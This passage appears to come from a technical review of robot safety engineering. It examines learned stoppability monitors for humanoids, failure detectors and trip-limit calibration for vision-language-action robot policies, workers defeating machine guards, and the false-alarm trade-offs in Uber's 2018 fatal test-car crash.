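To decide when to switch, the monitor needs to know from which states the fallback works. A humanoid has too many joints and possible contacts for engineers to calculate this exactly. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate it from simulated stops. They define stoppability as a probability:

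V(x) = P(the robot reaches the stopping posture within a set time, without a failure on the way, if the fallback starts in state x)

Mathematicians call this a reach-avoid problem, because the robot has to reach a stable stance while avoiding falls, forbidden collisions and movements beyond a joint's limits. In the stable stance, both feet are on the ground and the arms are raised alongside the body. A state counts as stoppable if V is at least some threshold α.

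The team studied one task, in which a Unitree G1 with 29 joints picks an object from a cart on a conveyor, walks to another area and puts the object down. To label a state, the researchers copied it into a simulator, started the fallback there and recorded whether the stop succeeded. The network, trained on many of these yes-or-no results, estimates how often a stop from a similar state succeeds.

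Most states in a normal run are easy to classify, so sampling them evenly wastes simulations. The team's method, PRISM, concentrates on the difficult ones:

1. Record three runs of the task, simulate stops from evenly spaced moments and train a first monitor.
2. Test the monitor on a separate set of labelled states to find where its errors are largest.
3. Record three more runs, and sample moments densely where the robot enters those difficult regions and sparsely elsewhere.
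4. Simulate stops from the new samples, retrain the monitor on all the data and repeat.

After 17 rounds, PRISM had used 7,339 labelled states from 54 simulated runs. Its monitor recognised 87.9 percent of unstoppable states and 94.3 percent of stoppable ones. Even sampling of the same runs produced 12,564 labelled states, and the resulting monitor recognised 89.2 percent of unstoppable states and 94.8 percent of stoppable ones. PRISM needed about 42 percent fewer simulated stops for a slightly less accurate monitor. A monitor that used even sampling with about the same number of labels as PRISM recognised only 78.3 percent of unstoppable states.

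A threshold that misses fewer unstoppable states also raises more false alarms. The first three columns below come from Sun and colleagues' simulations. The last gives the total share of an ordinary run that the monitor would flag, calculated as if 30 percent of the states were unstoppable, which is close to the proportion in the simulated task.

| Threshold | Unstoppable states caught | Stoppable states passed | Share of all states flagged |
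|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% | 56% |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 78.6% | 45% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% | 37% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 89.1% | 96.8% | 29% |
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% | 25% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor misses about one in 160 of the states from which the robot can no longer stop safely, but it also flags almost four in ten of the states from which the robot still can. It would flag more than half of a normal run.

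In these results, lower thresholds are more cautious, but the paper defines a state as stoppable when V is at least α, so raising α should make the monitor stricter. The numbers would make sense if the threshold applied to the predicted chance that a state is *unstoppable*. An engineer who followed the definition and raised the value from 0.47 to 0.57 for extra safety would reduce detection from 99.4 to 81.5 percent. The whole range is only 0.1 wide, so a small shift in the network's output could change the false-alarm rate considerably.

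In this task, a safe stop usually becomes impossible because of a collision rather than a loss of balance. Sun and colleagues explain that most failed stops occurred when the robot's legs stayed still but its upper body hit something. The fallback moves the arms to their final posture without accounting for the surroundings. In a sample run, the monitor's warnings came mostly around the times the robot picked up the object and put it down, when its hands were presumably close to the conveyor. While the robot was walking, the monitor mostly rated it as safe to stop.

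The robot therefore has to pass through unstoppable states to do its job. Even a perfect monitor would flag about 30 percent of the simulated run, and starting the fallback each time would drive the arms into the obstacles the monitor had predicted they would hit. Improving the fallback would help more than improving the monitor. For instance, withdrawing the hands before raising the arms could make many of these states stoppable. Sun and colleagues suggest refining the fallback in this way and adding recovery controllers that first bring the robot to a state from which it can stop.

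Their trigger rule, which starts the fallback when the estimate of V drops below α, has a related weakness. The rule works if V declines gradually, because a stop that is 90 percent likely to succeed is still worth attempting. But the team reports that stops from a given state in this task nearly always have the same outcome, so V can drop from almost 1 to almost 0 as the hand moves a few centimetres. If the fallback starts only after that drop, the stop is already unsafe. Predicting the next state, as the Simplex rule does, would avoid this. Sun and colleagues leave the switching to future work, so their results show how well the monitor classifies states but not how many accidents it would prevent.

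The monitor also became less reliable when the floor had more grip. With the default simulation settings, it caught 88.8 percent of unstoppable states, and changing the joint damping or motor gains made almost no difference. When the researchers allowed higher floor friction, detection fell to 74.7 percent, more than doubling the share of unstoppable states it missed. The robot's feet slide a little when it brakes on a slippery floor, but with more grip they stay put and the robot tips over their edges. The monitor's training data included few falls of this kind. Replacing smooth concrete with rubber matting at a site could therefore invalidate the monitor even if the robot's software is unchanged.

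The team also tested the method on data from a real G1 robot, using five runs held out from the monitor's training. The monitor detected 94.1 percent of unstoppable states and raised no alarm in 70.0 percent of stoppable ones. With even sampling of the same training runs, the figures were 93.3 and 77.3 percent, so PRISM improved detection by less than one percentage point and produced noticeably more false alarms. Five runs are too few to show which is better, because neighbouring states in a run resemble each other.

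These figures are also weaker evidence about real stops than they may seem. The researchers recorded the real robot's states and replayed them in the simulator to find out whether a stop would have succeeded. They used an augmented-reality headset to show virtual obstacles around the robot, so any collisions happened only in simulation. This protected the robot, but it means the 94.1 percent figure measures agreement with the simulator. If the simulator's friction is wrong, the labels and the monitor have the same error, and the test does not reveal it.

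Sun and colleagues argue that detection above 99 percent satisfies SIL 2. But according to the Siemens study, which shares three authors with theirs, a learned monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

### Choosing between stopping and going down

When an emergency stop command arrives, the robot may already be unable to stop safely. If it attempts the stop anyway, it may fall while its motors are still working to hold it up. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes Safe-Stop, a method that chooses between two restraints when the command arrives. If stopping looks feasible, a learned policy stops the robot. Otherwise, the robot switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement without holding a position, so the robot sinks instead of dropping freely.

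The robot attempts the stop only if two estimators both indicate that it can succeed. The first learns from the actual outcomes of the stop policy, much as Sun and colleagues' monitor does. The second uses a Hamilton-Jacobi method, which works backwards through physical states to estimate whether the robot can still reach a stop without failing.

Requiring both estimators to agree that a stop is possible reduces wrong approvals but increases wrong rejections. Suppose each estimator wrongly approves 10 percent of impossible stops and wrongly rejects 10 percent of possible ones, and their errors are independent. Together they would approve only 1 percent of the impossible stops, but they would reject 19 percent of the possible ones. Each of those rejections would bring down a robot that could have stayed on its feet. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because both estimators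 describe the same robot and may share modelling mistakes, so the gain in safety would be smaller.

Neither the stop policy nor the estimators depend on what the robot was doing before the command. The same system can therefore be used for many tasks without retraining, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their monitor for one task in one place. However, most stops in the conveyor task failed because the robot hit its surroundings, and an estimator can predict such failures only if it has information about what is nearby.

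At least one legged robot on the market already uses damping as an emergency stop. According to Rainbow Robotics' manual page *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the button on the back of the four-legged RBQ puts all its joints into "High Damping", after which the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the control app instead cuts power to all the motors. The legs do not lock afterwards, so the robot can still slide or roll on a slope or stairs. The company warns that repeated unnecessary stops can add risk, because each one gives up controlled stability. This warning applies even more to a humanoid, which has further to fall and less support as it sinks.

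Damping also does not control where the robot lands or what it lands on. Meng and colleagues replaced this passive collapse with a learned fall, trained using a model of how the particular robot gets damaged. This reduces damage to the robot, but a fall that protects its head and joints is not necessarily the safest for a person standing beside it. If someone is within reach, the choice of restraint should also depend on where that person is.

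### How Agility's Digit learned to kneel

Agility Robotics ran into the fail-passive gap when it put Digit to commercial use. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's safety system changed. The third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, and the system shut down whenever communication with that controller failed. Shutting down is sensible for a machine that is safe without power, but it made Digit fall, even when the cause was an ordinary network fault.

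Agility next added an onboard safety controller that could intervene if the main control system made an error. It also gave Digit a category 1 stop, which works even when communication fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the new controller provides safety functions rated PL d. By the Siemens study's reasoning, such a rating can cover the command to stop without covering the balancing the robot must do while stopping. Agility judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

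The company designed its next model, Digit 5, to work without the barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) covered the launch on 15 September 2026. An onboard Nvidia computer uses the robot's sensors to detect people, and the robot can move out of the way, stand still or sit down. In *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

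Kneeling addresses the fail-passive gap. It lowers the robot's centre of mass, so any fall is shorter. If the kneeling posture is also stable without power, the robot no longer needs its balance controller once it is down, so cutting the power is safe again. Standing still is quicker and interrupts the work less, but the robot has to keep balancing next to the person. Moving aside avoids the interruption if the robot correctly predicts where the person is going.

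Each response needs its own trigger distance because each takes a different amount of time. If kneeling took 1.5 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.4 m before the robot was down. Someone who appeared from behind a corner 2 m away would therefore reach the robot before it finished kneeling. The robot would have to slow down or kneel before reaching such a corner, even if it had detected no one, or the site would need longer sightlines.

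## Detecting failure in robots run by learned policies

A humanoid must be down before a person reaches it, and from that simple requirement an engineer can calculate when it must start to kneel. But many robot arms now run on controllers whose correct behaviour nobody can state in advance. One example is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learns from recorded demonstrations, so no programmer has specified the path it should take, and the right path changes whenever someone moves an object such as a cup.

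A learned policy can fail while every speed, force and distance stays within its limits. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated arm that was told to put the largest bowl into the left compartment of a dish drainer but dropped it into the right one. A gentle movement to the wrong place exceeds no speed or force limit, and tracking error does not reveal the mistake if the arm follows the policy's wrong command.

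Researchers have therefore developed failure scores, which are numbers that a detector recalculates each time the policy plans its next movements and that should rise when the policy is failing. A failure score can trigger a restraint just as any other measured quantity can, once engineers know what the score measures and where to set its limit.

### A failed task is not always dangerous

In nearly all of this research, "failure" means that the robot did not complete its task, so leaving a mushroom on the table counts as a failure even though it endangers no one. A robot that swings a knife past someone's face before putting it in the right drawer has succeeded, and a detector trained on task outcomes learns to treat that run as normal. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that unsafe behaviour can persist in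 runs that count as successes. They accept reliability as evidence of safety only if researchers tie it explicitly to a hazard.

The failures that Podolinsky and colleagues recorded show that task failure is only loosely connected to physical danger. In their largest simulated set, 1,258 of 2,180 runs failed. The robot acted on the wrong object in 37 percent of the failures, got stuck in 14 percent, and chose the wrong destination in 12 percent. Only 11 percent involved knocking over, pushing away or dropping something, the category closest to physical danger. On a real arm, 57 percent of the failures were missed or insecure grasps and 9 percent displaced an object.

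Even these categories do not determine whether a failure is dangerous. Picking up the wrong object is harmless if the object is a sponge but dangerous if it is a pan of hot oil. A trigger condition for safety therefore needs information that the failure score lacks, such as what the gripper is holding and whether anyone is within the robot's reach.

### Three kinds of failure score

| Score | What the detector compares | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
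|---|---|---|---|
| Plan disagreement | Each new plan with the previous one | Plans that overlap in time | A wrong plan that the policy sticks to |
| Distance from familiar data | The policy's internal activity with its activity on training data | The training data | Failures in familiar-looking scenes |
| Classifier on internal activity | Activity in successful runs with activity in failed ones | Recorded failures | Failures unlike the recorded ones |

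Plan disagreement can be measured because many VLAs plan further ahead than they act. One widely used model, π0, plans 50 small movements, carries out the first five, then makes a new plan from new camera images. The last 45 movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first 45 of the new one. If the two plans differ widely over that period, the policy may no longer be acting consistently.

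Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure the average gap between the gripper positions in the two plans and divide it by the distance the gripper covers in the new plan. A 2 cm gap scores 0.05 if the gripper is moving 40 cm, but 0.5 if it is moving 4 cm towards a slot. The policy may change its plan for a good reason, so the team averages the score over time, and only persistent disagreement raises an alarm. An older method samples many plans at every step to compare their whole distributions, but with 32 samples per step it was too slow for the team to use in real time.

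The second kind of score uses the numbers inside the policy's neural network. Engineers run the network on its training data once and record the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. During operation, the detector calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance of the current numbers f from that mean:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 is three standard deviations away, so d² is 9. A large distance means that the situation is unfamiliar to the policy. However, the robot may handle an unfamiliar tablecloth perfectly well. In tests by Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, a detector of this kind had a balanced accuracy of 67.0 percent on familiar tasks and 51.3 percent on new ones, where guessing gives 50. (Balanced accuracy is the average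 of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs left alone.)

VLA-FAIL combines the first two scores and raises an alarm when either passes its limit. It needs no recorded failures and adds only 1 to 3 ms to each planning step. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with two VLAs on six real tasks, running each policy about 80 times per task. Plan disagreement worked well when the robot became jerky, and distance worked better when it kept retrying the same movement. The combination was among the three best methods on nearly every task, but it did not always beat the individual scores. With one VLA on a kitchen task, disagreement alone scored 0.99 on a scale that combines precision with the share of failures caught, distance alone scored 0.62, and the combination scored 0.74. An alarm triggered by either score also raises the false alarms of the weaker one.

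According to Seligmann and colleagues, both scores can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. This gap is serious if the most common failure is reaching smoothly for the wrong object, as it was in Podolinsky and colleagues' simulations.

A classifier can learn to recognise such failures from examples. SAFE, a 2025 detector that later studies use as a baseline, is a small neural network that computes a failure score from the policy's internal activity. Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on new tasks with the policy OpenVLA and found 77.5 percent for the better version of SAFE and 83.4 percent for their own classifier. They also tested a general vision-language model that judged from camera images whether the robot was failing. It was less accurate than their classifier and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while the classifier took about a millisecond.

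Most classifiers don't show why they raised an alarm. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, split the policy's internal activity into features that they can name, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "about to close the gripper". If "about to close the gripper" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy will probably close it too early. On the VLA π0.5, these features detected failures about as well as the full internal activity, with half the false alarms. Because the names describe steps in a task, they are more useful to an engineer diagnosing a fault than to a restraint that must recognise hazards.

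### Dating the start of a failure

To train a failure classifier, researchers must label which moments of a failed run count as failing. SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as failure, including those before anything went wrong. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that these wrong labels make normal and failing behaviour harder to tell apart, so alarms come too early or too late.

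The researchers went through runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. If it recovered and finished the job, they marked the recovery too, so a successful run could contain a stretch marked as failure. To reduce the labelling, they first trained the detector on automatic signs of trouble, such as plan disagreement or frozen movements, then labelled only the 15 percent of runs about which the detector was least certain.

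Ma and colleagues then measured how often a randomly chosen failing moment scored higher than a normal one. On new tasks with π0, this figure was 90.5 percent for the better version of FailureSpot and 76.6 percent for the better version of SAFE. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot did no better than SAFE, at 66.5 percent against 67.7 percent. These two detectors differ in more than their labels, but Park and colleagues changed only the labels and found that labelling whole runs as failure lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points on both policies they tried.

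Park and colleagues' own method does not need the start of each failure to be marked in the training data. It trains the detector so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. It then takes the sharpest rise in the score as the provisional start of the failure, and trains the detector to give a higher average score after that point than before it. On a real arm doing new kitchen tasks, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 97.2 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for SAFE. But an alarm that comes after the robot has dropped the plate still counts as correct under this measure.

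Podolinsky and colleagues designed their detector, VLA-TuG, to raise the alarm before that point. They define the failure time as the earliest moment when the mistake that caused the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, they use the moment when a human operator would take over. If the robot is merely too slow, they use the end of the run. They used Google's Gemini model to assign the times from videos, for about one cent per failed run.

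VLA-TuG reads the policy's internal activity each time the policy makes a plan, and a small network with a memory of earlier steps turns that activity into a score. The team trained the network with four ways of labelling failed runs. The table shows the percentage of failures detected at or before the failure time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40 percent. A perfect detector would get 100, and one that flagged runs at random from the first step would get about 20.

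| Moments labelled as failure in a failed run | New tasks | New combinations of objects and skills | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to the failure time, with later ones left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| The last 2.4 s before it, with later ones left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| The whole run | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 s before it and everything after | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

Leaving the moments after a failure out of the training data helps because a robot that has already dropped a bowl looks different from one that is about to drop it. A detector trained on those moments learns to recognise failures that have already happened, when it is too late for a restraint to prevent them.

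The best labelling in the table also counts the normal opening seconds of a failed run as failure, which Ma and colleagues object to. The disagreement arises partly because the tests differ. Ma and colleagues reward a detector for high scores throughout the failing stretch, while Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised at or before the failure time, however early. VLA-TuG may therefore score higher by recognising scenes in which the policy usually fails. An alarm based on the scene predicts that the job will fail at some point, so it is a good reason to call a person before the robot starts but a poor reason to brake hard ten seconds later.

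The failure time is uncertain. When the team moved every failure time two seconds later, all detectors appeared to improve, and VLA-TuG kept its rank on the main simulated benchmark. On the real arm, its lead was so small that SAFE overtook it after a shift of one second. Seligmann and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how early in the run the alarm comes, without using a failure time. They consider any single point arbitrary when a robot may retry. Engineers can use this measure to compare detectors, but not to set a deadline.

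None of these definitions allows for the restraint's response time. In VLA-TuG's results, an alarm counts as early even if it comes in the same planning step as the mistake, although the arm would still need time to stop. In the main simulated benchmark, the policy makes a new plan every 400 ms, so the score can be 400 ms old when the restraint reacts. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time.

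### Turning a score into a trip limit

A failure score of 0.6 may be alarming for one policy and routine for another, so engineers set the limit from successful runs. They usually use conformal calibration, which sets the limit so that a new successful run will trip it with at most a chosen probability α.

Suppose an engineer has recorded 100 successful runs and accepts a false alarm in at most 10 percent of successful runs.

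1. Run the detector on each recording and note the highest score it reaches.
2. Sort the 100 highest scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so k = 91.
4. Use the 91st value as the trip limit. If it is 0.62, the restraint activates when the score goes above 0.62.

The method works because a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the ten places above the 91st value, which has a probability of 10 in 101, or 9.9 percent. The engineer does not have to assume any particular distribution for the scores.

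| Accepted false-alarm rate | Rank of the trip limit among 100 runs | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81st | 19.8% |
| 10% | 91st | 9.9% |
| 5% | 96th | 5.0% |
| 1% | 100th | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | None | The detector never trips |

For a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the formula sets the limit at the 101st of 100 values, which does not exist, so no finite limit satisfies it. An engineer who wants at most one false alarm in a thousand successful runs needs recordings of at least 999 successful runs.

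The 9.9 percent is also an average over the sets of 100 runs that the engineer might have recorded. The limit from any one set could easily have a true false-alarm rate between 5 and 16 percent. The calculation uses no failed runs, so it gives no information about missed failures. A random-number generator calibrated in the same way would have the same bound on false alarms.

Some detectors use a limit that changes during the run. Park and colleagues set it higher in the middle of a task, when successful runs vary more, and lower at the start. Seligmann and colleagues keep the limit constant because their runs differ too much in length to be compared second by second.

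### Bounding false alarms and missed failures together

VLA-TuG's calibration uses failed runs as well as successful ones. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α, a minimum share β of failures to catch by the failure time, and an accepted risk δ that the calibration is wrong. The method looks for trip limits that satisfy:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and share caught early ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

Podolinsky and colleagues set δ to 10 percent and test up to 181 candidate limits. For each one, they count the false alarms among the successful calibration runs and the early alarms among the failed ones. They accept a limit only if both counts would be very unlikely for a detector that broke either bound. Because testing many candidates raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck, each test uses a strict threshold of 0.25 percent.

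Suppose the engineer has 80 successful and 100 failed runs, and asks for at most 20 percent false alarms and at least 35 percent of failures caught early. Twenty percent of 80 is 16, but 16 false alarms would not be convincing evidence of a true rate below 20 percent. To pass the test, a limit must cause at most 6 false alarms and catch at least 50 of the 100 failures early, not just 35. The method picks the passing limit that catches the most failures. If none passes, it returns no limit.

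The team tested this in 14 simulated experiments, each with some tasks held back to serve as new ones. On familiar tasks, both bounds held in every experiment for which the method returned a limit. The table shows the results on new tasks. Its last column is for the simpler method from the previous worked example, applied to the same detector.

| Bounds requested (false alarms, caught early) | Experiments with a certified limit | False-alarm bound held | Early-catch bound held | False-alarm bound held, simpler method |
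|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10%, any share | 0 of 14 | – | – | 7 of 14 |
| At most 15%, at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| At most 20%, at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
| At most 25%, at least 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 |
| At most 30%, at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| At most 40%, at least 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
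| At most 50%, at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

On new tasks, the false-alarm bound therefore held in 40 to 86 percent of the certified experiments. For the same targets, the simpler method's bound held in at most 21 percent of all 14 experiments, and the time-varying version's bound held in at most 29 percent.

These figures make VLA-TuG look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the experiments in which its calibration found no acceptable limit, and those may have been the hardest ones. The older methods also have a weaker guarantee, which covers the false-alarm rate only on average, so a single limit can exceed its target without violating it. The joint calibration avoids that by being cautious, so it detects fewer failures. With a 20 percent false-alarm target on new tasks, its limits caught 37 percent of failures early with 15.5 percent false alarms,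 while the simpler method caught 62 percent with 37 percent false alarms. Several experiments used the same new tasks, so the percentages indicate only a trend.

Depending on the target, the method returned no limit in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. The number could not exceed 7 at these targets, because the team reported the highest early-catch share that the method could certify in at least half of the experiments. When the method returns no limit, the engineer learns before deployment that the available evidence does not support the requested rates. The simpler method returns a limit from the same data, and the engineer may discover only in operation that it trips on a third of good runs or misses most failures.

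The method may return no limit because there are too few calibration runs, even if the score is good. Even with no false alarms, it needs at least 27 successful runs to certify a 20 percent bound. The team had only 12 to 14 per experiment on the real arm, so the certified results all come from simulation. If the method returns no limit, the engineer can record more runs, improve the detector, or accept weaker bounds and pair the alarm with a milder restraint.

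Results on the real arm were much weaker. VLA-TuG scored 47.6 on familiar real tasks but only 25.8 on a new one, on a scale where random flagging scores about 20. A site that gives its robot a new job should treat the score as untested until the site has recorded runs of that job.

### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

A calibrated limit can also become invalid when the task stays the same. Somebody may put a new lamp over the table, leave a toy beside the bowl or say "grab the cube" instead of "pick up the cube". These changes alter the policy's internal activity, and therefore the failure score, even if the robot still completes the task.

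In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) make such changes deliberately. They add distracting objects, change the background and have ChatGPT reword the instructions, then let the policy attempt the task again. They use the new runs to train the detector and set its limit. Changing the scene and the wording together worked better than changing either alone.

They compared this with SAFE on a real arm, in conditions that included new objects, clutter and different lighting. The area under the curve of failures caught against false alarms rose from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 with a related policy. The curve covers only the limits the team tried, so these figures are better evidence of an improvement than of how good the detector is.

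The F1 score, another of their measures, can be misleading. It combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With π0 on the real arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST scored 0.54. But most of the test runs failed, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73, though a restraint triggered by it would never let the robot work.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily. It extends the calibration only to changes that somebody anticipated and recorded. A specification should therefore list these changes and the policy version, since retraining changes the internal activity that the detector reads.

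### Using a failure score as a trigger

Seligmann and colleagues state that a robot working around people cannot rely on their detector alone for safety. The same applies to the other detectors. The certified limits for VLA-TuG guaranteed that at most 65 percent of failures would be caught early, and that required accepting false alarms in up to half of the successful runs. Missing a third of the events that should trigger it would be unacceptable for a safety function.

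The score can still activate restraints that do little harm when activated by mistake. An arm can slow down when the score passes a first limit and pause, with its power on, at a second. It can also call a person, but people take seconds to respond, so the arm should pause first. In a demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, the arm paused on an alarm, another program nudged the gripper towards the right object or place, and the policy then finished the task. They showed individual examples and did not measure how often this works. Whether an alarm justifies interrupting the task also depends on how often such alarms are true.

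Pausing can cause harm with some robots. An arm that stops while tilting a full kettle keeps pouring, and a humanoid should pause only when it can stop safely.

The limits on speed, force and distance must apply whatever the score is. A high score may tighten them, for example by lowering the permitted speed while someone is within reach or the gripper holds a blade, but a low score must never loosen them. A policy can produce smooth, consistent motion in a familiar setting and still move a knife towards a hand.

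## Keeping false trips rare enough

An alarm that pauses one in five good runs wastes time, and it may also lead people who work beside the machine to disable the safeguard. Once disabled, the safeguard protects nobody, however well it detects real hazards. Designers face the same pressure and may weaken the restraint before the machine reaches its users.

### Guards that workers switch off

Between 2020 and 2022, Germany's accident insurers asked 839 people, mostly safety specialists, how often workers defeat the safeguards on machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports an average estimate of 27.2 percent of machines. That includes 10 percent on which the safeguard is permanently out of action. On the remainder of those machines, workers defeat it only for certain tasks. About a quarter of the respondents knew of a resulting accident at a company they worked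 for or supervised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

These figures are estimates by people who chose to answer, not counts from inspections. They also give little sign of progress in metalworking. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reported safety experts' estimates that workers permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices in metalworking and temporarily defeated another 23 percent. In the newer survey, the estimated share of machines with defeated devices in wood and metal companies is 39.6 percent. The comparison is loose because the older figures are shares of devices and the newer one is a share of machines.

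Neither survey gives a figure for false trips, so the evidence that false trips lead people to defeat guards is indirect. Workers defeat guards most often while troubleshooting, setting up or repairing a machine, when they need to watch it move. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes this to machines that have no safe mode for such work. In DGUV's survey, 15 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat light barriers, pressure mats and similar devices, compared with 45 percent for movable guards. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. A light curtain that stopped a robot whenever someone walked past would lose that advantage.

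Half the respondents reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, 37 percent reported an accident, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. Other differences between the companies may explain part of that gap, but specification writers should not rely on supervisors to keep an irritating trigger switched on.

### The one-second hold in Uber's test car

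In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 s before the impact.

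Avoiding her now required an emergency manoeuvre. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in emergencies while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down instead of at the road.

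When the hold ended, 0.2 s before the impact, another rule allowed the car to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

Besides imposing the hold, Uber weakened the braking by limiting how fast it could build up to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 s to reach its full 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at 31 to 35 mph under that limit, and at about 23 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. An engineer who removes one measure against false trips should therefore check how much the remaining ones still limit the robot's response.

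Uber removed the hold after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so the report is weak evidence about faster driving. The larger improvement was in detection, because the new software kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the car with the new software started to brake more than 4 s before the original impact. With that much warning, the car has time to confirm a hazard and still stop.

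### How often an alarm is true

Whether people trust a trigger depends on how many of its alarms are true, and that share cannot be read from the detector's test results alone. It also depends on how often the robot fails. If p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

P(failure, given an alarm) = p·d ÷ ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

The table applies this to a detector that catches 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of successful runs.

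| Runs that fail | True alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

In the table's last row, an operator who checked every alarm would find about 55 false alarms for each real failure. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. Improving the policy also makes each alarm from the same detector less likely to be true. Once a robot's failure rate has fallen from one run in ten to one in a hundred, five out of six of its alarms are false.

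Researchers usually test detectors on policies that fail often, because they need failures to measure detection. Podolinsky and colleagues use the formula to calculate the lowest share of alarms that could be true under their certified limits, and get 58 to 71 percent. But in their largest simulated set, 58 percent of runs failed. With limits of 15 percent on false alarms and 15 percent on failures caught early, the formula returns the failure rate, so the guarantee adds nothing to what the engineer already knew. With their limits of 20 percent on false alarms and 35 percent on failures caught early, the guaranteed share of true alarms is about 70 percent in that set, but would be 1.7 percent for a robot that failed one run in a hundred.

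### Replaying a run to see what a trip would achieve

Even a true alarm may come too late to help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured what acting on an alarm would achieve. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and a version of OpenVLA, on simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects on a table. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the policy normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 control steps.
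2. Restore a saved state, and either let the policy continue or first run a short scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, sometimes lowers and opens its gripper, and pulls back.
3. Repeat each option at least four times with small random disturbances, and count how often the robot completes the task in the time left.
4. Find the latest saved state from which the chance of success is at least 50 percent. This is the last recoverable state for that option.

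The estimate in step 4 is deliberately cautious. Where the team made only four replays, three had to succeed. Restored runs also followed the original exactly in all 3,000 of the team's tests.

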